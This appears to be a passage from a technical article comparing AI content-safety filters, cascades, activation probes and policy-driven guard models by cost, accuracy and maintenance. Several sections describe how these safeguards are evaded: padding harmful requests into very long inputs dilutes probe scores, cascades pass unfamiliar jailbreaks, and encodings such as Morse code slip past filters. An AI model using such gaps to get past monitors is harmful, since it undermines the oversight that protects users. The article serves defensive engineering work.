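average cost = 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.15

Closing the gap makes the system two and a half times as expensive, but still far cheaper than running the second stage on everything.

Cascades are better at avoiding false alarms because they block an acceptable item only if both stages flag it. The first stage can therefore flag items on weak evidence. When violations are rare, nearly all the items it sends to the second stage are harmless, so the share it sends, p, is close to its false-positive rate.

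The average delay per page is also low but, like a median, it can mislead. If each page has a 5% chance of going to the second stage, a question that retrieves 40 pages has an 87% chance of sending at least one there. The main model can start on the other pages in the meantime if the software allows it.

### TikTok's router

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok built for short videos. The first stage, a router, turns each new video into a vector and compares it with the vectors of known high-risk videos. Clustering software or human annotators choose these examples. The router filters out the 97.5% of traffic that isn't similar enough to any of them.

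The remaining videos go to a fine-tuned version of LLaVA, a general text-and-image model whose language model has 7 billion parameters. It outputs a single token, "yes" or "no", which the system converts into a score. The table gives each model's best F1 across all thresholds.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Conventional classifier for video and text | 36.81 |
| LLaVA, without fine-tuning | 31.32 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 61.29 |

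Without fine-tuning, the larger model did worse than the classifier it was meant to replace. Fine-tuning took about 20 hours on eight GPUs and used 2% as much human-labelled data as the conventional classifier.

These scores describe only the second stage, because the team drew its 50,000 test videos from those the router had passed on. The test can't show how many violations the router discarded, so r1 in the formula remains unknown. The paper acknowledges a risk of missed violations. A new kind of harmful video that resembles none of the stored examples seems especially likely to be missed.

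The live trial had more encouraging results. Across 12 kinds of violation, the number of moderation actions rose by 41% and precision improved by 19%. The new system evidently caught videos that the old one had missed, but these figures do not measure how many both missed.

Wang, Shi and colleagues report that the cascade costs 1.5% as much as running the large model on every video. But the router sends 2.5% of videos to the large model, so the formula gives at least 2.5% even if the router costs nothing. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The saving is still very large if the true figure is 2.5%.

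The large model receives video frames and a written question, but not the soundtrack. The main results aren't broken down by language. An operator would need to add a speech filter before relying on this design for the Hindi talk.

### Anthropic's falling overhead

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, checked users' prompts and the model's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They increased the computation needed to run the model by about 23%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how the company reduced this overhead. The table compares four versions that Anthropic tested for the paper. Here, an "attack" means an attempt that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

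| System | Computing cost | Attacks found per million attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Reading the prompt and answer together made the system harder to fool but raised its cost by 50%. A cascade, a newer second-stage model and more efficient software then cut the cost by a factor of 5.4 without making attacks noticeably easier to find. The cascade accounts for a factor of 1.8, and the newer model and software together account for a factor of three.

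The first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage's cost is 1, the formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share the paper reports. The predicted saving is a factor of 2.3, somewhat better than the reported 1.8, perhaps because the published figures are rounded.

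Anthropic replaced the first stage with a probe because that stage used so much of the computation that improving the second would have saved little. The probe reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. The paper estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

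If the final version uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation, which added 23%, the new overhead is about 0.8%. This is only an estimate, because the versions protected different Claude models and the 23% comes from the earlier paper.

The new version also refuses slightly more live queries than the cascade without a probe. All of these tests used text conversations, and the results aren't broken down by language.

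### Why long inputs defeated Google's probes

Kramár and colleagues report similar savings from their cascade for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which a probe handles the clear cases and a Gemini model judges the uncertain ones. When it sent about 8% of prompts to the Gemini model, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the model alone, though the error bars were wide.

The paper also reports that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash can outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The formula gives about a twelfth for a cascade that defers 8% of prompts, because the probe costs almost nothing to run. A fiftieth would mean deferring about 2%. The two figures may come from different threshold settings, or the deferred prompts may have been shorter than average, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

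The probe can flag the clearest violations by itself, which changes the recall calculation. If it flags 50% of violations outright and defers another 40% to a model that catches 95% of those, recall is 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.88. If it sent all 90% to the model instead, recall would be 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The savings depend on a probe that works on inputs as long as real ones. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with computer code. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful ones had a request for help with a cyberattack before, after or between large collections of code.

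| How the classifier reaches its score | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe: average weighted by learned importance | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe: highest single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Probe: highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |

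Weighting the average does little to stop harmless text from diluting the score, because the small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens still add up.

Using the highest score fixes the dilution but makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If one harmless token in a million gets a very high score by accident, the chance of at least one such token is 0.1% in a 1,000-token prompt and about 59% in a 900,000-token prompt. Averaging scores over ten tokens before taking the highest removes most isolated spikes, and a harmful sentence still stands out.

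A probe trained directly on long prompts missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Training it cost 22 times as much, partly because the stored internal states no longer fit in the processors' memory.

An 8,000-token page is about as long as the longest "short" attacks in these tests, which had up to 10,000 tokens. Ten such pages in the main model's context total 80,000 tokens, which falls between the two test sets. An operator could avoid much of the problem by scoring each page's tokens separately. The tests used only text prompts about cyberattacks, mostly mixed with code at the longer lengths, and the results aren't separated by language. Scanned pages and recordings would need separate tests.

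### One token or a written explanation

A language model can process the tokens of a page in parallel, but it writes its answer one token at a time. A guard that writes out its reasoning therefore takes longer than one of the same size that returns only a score.

At an assumed 100 tokens a second, GuardReasoner-Omni takes about 1.8 seconds to write its average answer of 177 tokens, a second less than before its developers penalised long answers. A guard that answers with one token would take a hundredth of a second to write it.

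The share of the price that comes from reasoning depends on the length of the input. GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written. Reading an 8,000-token page costs $0.0112, and writing 177 tokens of reasoning adds $0.0008, or 7%. For a 50-token chat prompt, the same reasoning costs about 11 times as much as reading the prompt. Tests on chat prompts can therefore greatly overstate the relative cost of reasoning for documents. The reasoning adds the same delay in both cases.

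According to Cloudflare's figures, Clef fetched, rendered and classified a website in 2.2 seconds, while gpt-oss-120b, a general model that reasons in writing, took 4.7 seconds in the same workflow. The models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Delay can also vary with the type of output within one model. On a simple picture, Moondream 3.1, a small vision model, takes about 770 milliseconds to answer a question in words and about 160 milliseconds to mark where an object is.

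Longer reasoning doesn't always improve the verdict. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a weighted error of 2.21%, compared with 2.04% for the cheaper Flash. Their cost comparison understated Pro's cost because it treated Pro's reasoning tokens as free, and Pro often wrote many more than the 128-token minimum they had set. NVIDIA found that reasoning barely changed its newer guard's average score on custom policies.

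An operator can keep most of the speed by asking the guard for a score first and for reasoning only when the score is close to the threshold. If 5% of pages need reasoning, a guard that writes 177 tokens of it each time would average about nine tokens per page. Pages with clear scores could go straight to the main model, and a reviewer would still get an explanation for the doubtful ones.

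## Keeping a filter up to date

A filter that handles the Hindi page well today will still need changes. The operator may add a rule to the policy, or pages may start arriving in Sindhi or in a file format the system has never handled. The developer of the main model may also release a stronger model.

| Change | Filter pipeline | Unified guard | Main-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | Label examples, retrain each classifier the rule concerns, reset its threshold | Edit the policy if the guard takes one; otherwise label examples and retrain | Edit the instructions |
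| New language | Add a translator, check that text and speech recognition support the language, update the language detector | Test the guard on the language; if it does badly, add labelled examples and retrain | Test the model on the language; if it does badly, translate first |
| New file format | Add a converter or classifier and send the files to it | Convert the file to a format the guard accepts, or add an encoder and retrain | Convert the file, or wait for a model that accepts it |
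| Stronger main model | Find out what the new model can read that the filters can't, and add filters for it | Make the same comparison, then retrain or replace the guard | Rerun every test, because the judge has changed too |

In a cascade, the operator has to update both stages, or the first may let newly banned pages through without the second checking them. An activation probe needs the most work when the main model changes, because its weights fit the old model's internal vectors. The developer has to run the labelled examples through the new model, choose a layer again and train a new probe.

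When operators upgrade the main model, they may also need to update its filters. The new model may be able to interpret Morse code or romanised slang that the old one couldn't, so a gap in the filters that was harmless before can now let usable content through. This is easy to overlook because the filters still work as they did before. Operators can test the model and the filters on the same passages in each language, format and encoding, then block or escalate whatever only the model can interpret.

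### Writing a rule as a question

Retraining a classifier for a new rule can take little compute, as with LionGuard 2, but people still have to label examples. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard for text and images that needs neither retraining nor labeled examples for a new rule. Like gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral takes the rule at run time, but it answers with a single token instead of writing out its reasoning.

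*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) divides each request into three fields. The "instruct" field gives the context and how strict to be, the "query" field contains one yes-or-no question, and the "document" field holds the content to check. To ban film spoilers, an operator would write the query "Does this text reveal how a film ends?" The guard turns its logits for "yes" and "no" into a score and, by default, flags content that scores above 0.5.

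The team trained this 3-billion-parameter model on about 54.1 million samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million generated texts and 4.5 million samples with images. Public datasets categorize harm differently, so the team converted them all into yes-or-no questions.

The generated texts train Shieldstral to tell similar rules apart. A language model takes a harmless text and two related rules, such as those against physical violence and kidnapping, and rewrites the text to break the first but not the second. It also writes a question about each rule. Shieldstral then learns to answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, which it could not do if it only recognised harm in general.

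For testing, the team wrote a separate set of 52 narrow categories and reversed the method by asking the same question about two similar texts. The table shows how training affected results on a validation version of this test and on Aegis 2.0, an ordinary safety benchmark.

| Training | Precision, new categories | Recall, new categories | F1, new categories | F1, Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
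| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1 | 88.5 |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7 | 88.0 |

The generated data doubled recall, but it also made the model flag far too many texts. The paper's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about half of the texts that didn't break the rule. To correct this, the team merged the weights of both trained versions with those of the general model Ministral-3B-Instruct, which cut wrong flags to roughly an eighth.

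Shieldstral scored 91.3 on the final test, compared with 94.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model nearly seven times its size. This is a good result for a guard that outputs one token, but the test categories weren't entirely new to it. Ten of their 12 broad groups have a loose counterpart in the training data, and none is as far from ordinary safety rules as a ban on spoilers would be. Majumdar and colleagues found that Shieldstral flagged far too many real Bluesky posts.

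Mistral lists 12 supported languages for its guard model, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*: English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Russian. Hindi is not on the list, and the model doesn't accept audio or video. Mistral also warns that transliterated text and very long documents can make the model less reliable, and recommends keeping inputs within the 32,000-token length used in training. To check a Hindi page that includes a recorded talk, an operator would probably have to transcribe the talk and translate everything, so Shieldstral would be only one part of a pipeline.

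Mistral recommends one rule per question, so checking content against ten rules takes ten requests. The question comes before the document, so the system can't reuse its computation on a long page for the next question. But adding a question doesn't change the answers to the existing ones. The operator can instead list all the categories in the instructions and ask whether the content is unsafe. That takes one request, but adding a category could change verdicts on the others.

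### Testing the wording

When the rule is part of the prompt, any edit to its wording can change the filter's behaviour. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* with four small general models that judged records of AI agents' actions. They reworded a safety policy, and three people checked that each version still meant the same thing. A model can also change its answer when it receives the same prompt twice, so they measured how often that happened and subtracted it from the rate of changes after rewording.

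Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this baseline. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy was the most disruptive edit in three of the four models. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one, which is a real change in meaning, changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after rewording than when the prompt stayed the same. The problem may therefore be worse for the small, cheap models that operators prefer as filters, though results could differ for web pages.

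Even the way a prompt describes the judge's role can change the verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that a judge found more harm when it was called a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when it was given equivalent titles. The experiment doesn't establish which wording gave more accurate verdicts.

A guard can also ignore the rules it is given and flag anything that looks harmful. *LPG* (2026) tests for this by deleting only the rules that an item breaks, so that the right verdict becomes "safe". The general model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first, while the specialised guard DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. By contrast, *LLaVAShield* (2025) reports that its guard consistently switched to "safe" in the same kind of test. Versions of SingGuard scored between 0.65 and 0.74 on their developers'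 own test of following changed policies.

Before using a new rule, an operator can run the guard on items that break the rule and similar items that don't, once with each of several wordings of the rule and once with the rule deleted. With 200 items and five wordings, the test takes 1,200 requests. This is much less work than building a training set, but the operator has to repeat it whenever the wording or the guard changes.

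### Adding a component or retraining a shared model

An operator can add Sindhi to a pipeline by adding a Sindhi translator, without changing the Hindi one. Hindi verdicts should stay the same as long as the language detector still recognises Hindi. Urdu verdicts are more likely to change, because Sindhi is often written in a similar script and the updated detector may confuse the two.

Retraining a unified guard for Sindhi can change its verdicts in any language or format. Shieldstral lost 1.4 points on Aegis 2.0 when its developers added the generated policy data, and merging recovered about two-thirds of that loss. LionGuard 2 lost more in Tamil after its developers added translated data, and GuardReasoner-Omni lost more on harmless images, recordings and videos after guard training.

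Losses can be even larger in general models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model's accuracy on maths word problems fell by 32.5 percentage points after training on medical exam questions. Choosing training examples that would change the model only moderately reduced the loss to 2.5 points. A guard may lose less because its tasks are more alike than maths and medicine, but an operator still has to retest the old languages after adding a new one.

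An operator can sometimes handle a new file format without a new model by extracting the pictures from the file and sending them to any image filter.

New formats can also enter a system without the operator doing anything. Cloudflare announced in its *Changelog* that its search service would include GIF and BMP files the next time it updated a customer's index, with no change to the settings. A customer who had tested filters only on the older formats would then start retrieving descriptions of GIF and BMP files without having tested the filters on them.

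### Testing 180 combinations

An operator that covers six formats and 30 languages has to test up to 180 combinations, whether it uses one guard model or separate filters. A single model may support both Hindi and scans but fail on Hindi scans. In a pipeline that extracts text and then filters it, testing each step separately doesn't show whether both fail on the same pages.

One threshold is unlikely to suit every combination of language and format. At a threshold of 0.5, Shieldstral scored 91.4 on English prompts, 77.9 on Arabic ones and 55.5 on Indonesian ones. On models' responses, it scored higher in Indonesian (94.1) than in English (88.4). These scores combine two test sets that cover different languages, so some of the variation may come from the test items. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 guard also had very different false-positive rates on document images and science diagrams.

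The operator can set a separate threshold for each combination of format and language, choosing the lowest one that keeps false positives under, say, 1%. Suppose these thresholds are 0.55 for typed English and 0.85 for scanned Hindi. Using 0.55 for both would block too many harmless scans, and using 0.85 for both would miss English threats that score 0.7.

Each threshold needs enough test items. If a filter really had a false-positive rate of 1%, it would still pass 300 acceptable items without a false alarm about 5% of the time:

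0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

If a filter wrongly flags none of 300 acceptable items, that is reasonable evidence that its false positive rate is below 1%. Testing 300 acceptable items for each of the grid's 180 combinations takes 54,000 items, and 100 violating items per combination would add another 18,000. The operator should choose thresholds on one set of items and check them on another, which doubles the total to 144,000.

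Most operators couldn't collect that many, but they can test the busiest combinations fully, share thresholds between related languages, and escalate content from combinations they haven't tested. They should also expect false warnings. If each combination has a 5% chance of seeming to get worse when nothing has changed, about nine of the 180 will do so after each update. Retesting the combinations that seem worse with fresh items is better than adjusting their thresholds immediately.

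### Failing everywhere or in one place

A faulty update to a unified guard can affect all 180 combinations of format and language. In a pipeline, a faulty Hindi translator affects at most six, and faulty text recognition for scans affects 30. But a mistake in a shared English text filter affects nearly all of them.

With separate filters, failures are smaller but more frequent and harder to notice. Suppose each component has a 2% chance of developing a fault each month. With 24 independent components, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^24, or about 38%. If each handles an equal share of the content, the expected share of content affected is the same as with a single guard. But if a unified guard stops flagging anything, the total number of flags falls to zero and someone will probably notice, whereas a failed Sindhi speech recogniser might reduce the total by a tenth of a percent,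 which is easy to miss.

Rerunning a small control set for each combination every week would catch many of these faults. It wouldn't catch new slang that isn't in the set, so the operator also needs people to review a sample of the pages that passed.

Different kinds of filter can correct each other's mistakes. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple classifier based on word and character frequencies with a small neural network on jailbreak prompts. On familiar kinds of attack, only 23% of their errors overlapped. But a simple classifier placed first in a cascade confidently passed 72% of unfamiliar attacks, so those never reached the neural network. Running both filters on every item would avoid this but take more computation.

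Misses are easier to trace in a pipeline because a reviewer can read its intermediate texts. With a unified guard, the reviewer has to test different versions of the missed content. If the guard misses a scan of Hindi text but flags the same words typed, it probably couldn't read the scan. If it also misses the typed Hindi but flags an English translation, the problem is probably the language. If it misses all three, the rule or its wording may be at fault. The operator may then have to retrain the whole guard to fix the problem.

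### When a supplier changes the filter

An operator who uses a hosted filter may have to replace it at short notice. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Content Safety's weights on 16 March 2026 and a hosted version on 14 April. By late November, NVIDIA had marked the hosted version as deprecated and told users to move to another model. Its successor, Nemotron 3.5, uses the same base model, but an operator who switches still has to retest every threshold.

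In October, Cloudflare cut the price of its hosted Clef-flash model from $0.090 to $0.038 per million tokens and reduced the maximum input from 64,000 tokens to 24,000. Only 0.24% of customers' requests had exceeded the new limit, but the share could be much higher for an operator who screens long documents. A 60,000-token document that used to fit in one request now needs three, so the model can no longer connect a passage at the beginning with one at the end. The larger Clef model still accepts 64,000 tokens, but it costs more than two and a half times as much as Clef-flash did before the cut.

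Sometimes the whole service closes. Google's Jigsaw unit will close Perspective, its widely used filter for toxic comments, on 31 December 2026 and is offering no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Users had already faced less visible changes to the service. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) warned that Perspective's scores could change without notice and recommended rescoring a fixed set of texts to detect this.

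*Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions to ask a supplier about such changes, including how many days' notice it gives before retiring a model, whether it runs the old and new versions side by side for a while, and whether it repeats its safety tests after an update.

With open weights, an operator can keep a copy of the model and decide when to replace it. NVIDIA's and Cloudflare's changes affected only the hosted versions. Anyone can still run the Nemotron 3 weights, and Clef-flash accepts up to 256,000 tokens on an operator's own hardware. Shieldstral depends even less on its developer's servers, because Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says Mistral doesn't host it. The model fits on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, its licence allows commercial use, and other companies such as Baseten can host it.

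Running the model also means paying for idle hardware and updating the surrounding software. Shieldstral's recommended set-up needs a recent version of vLLM, a program for running language models. A later version might process images or text slightly differently, so the operator should rerun the control set after software updates too. A saved copy of the model also doesn't change as new slang and new kinds of harm appear, so it will eventually need retraining or replacement.
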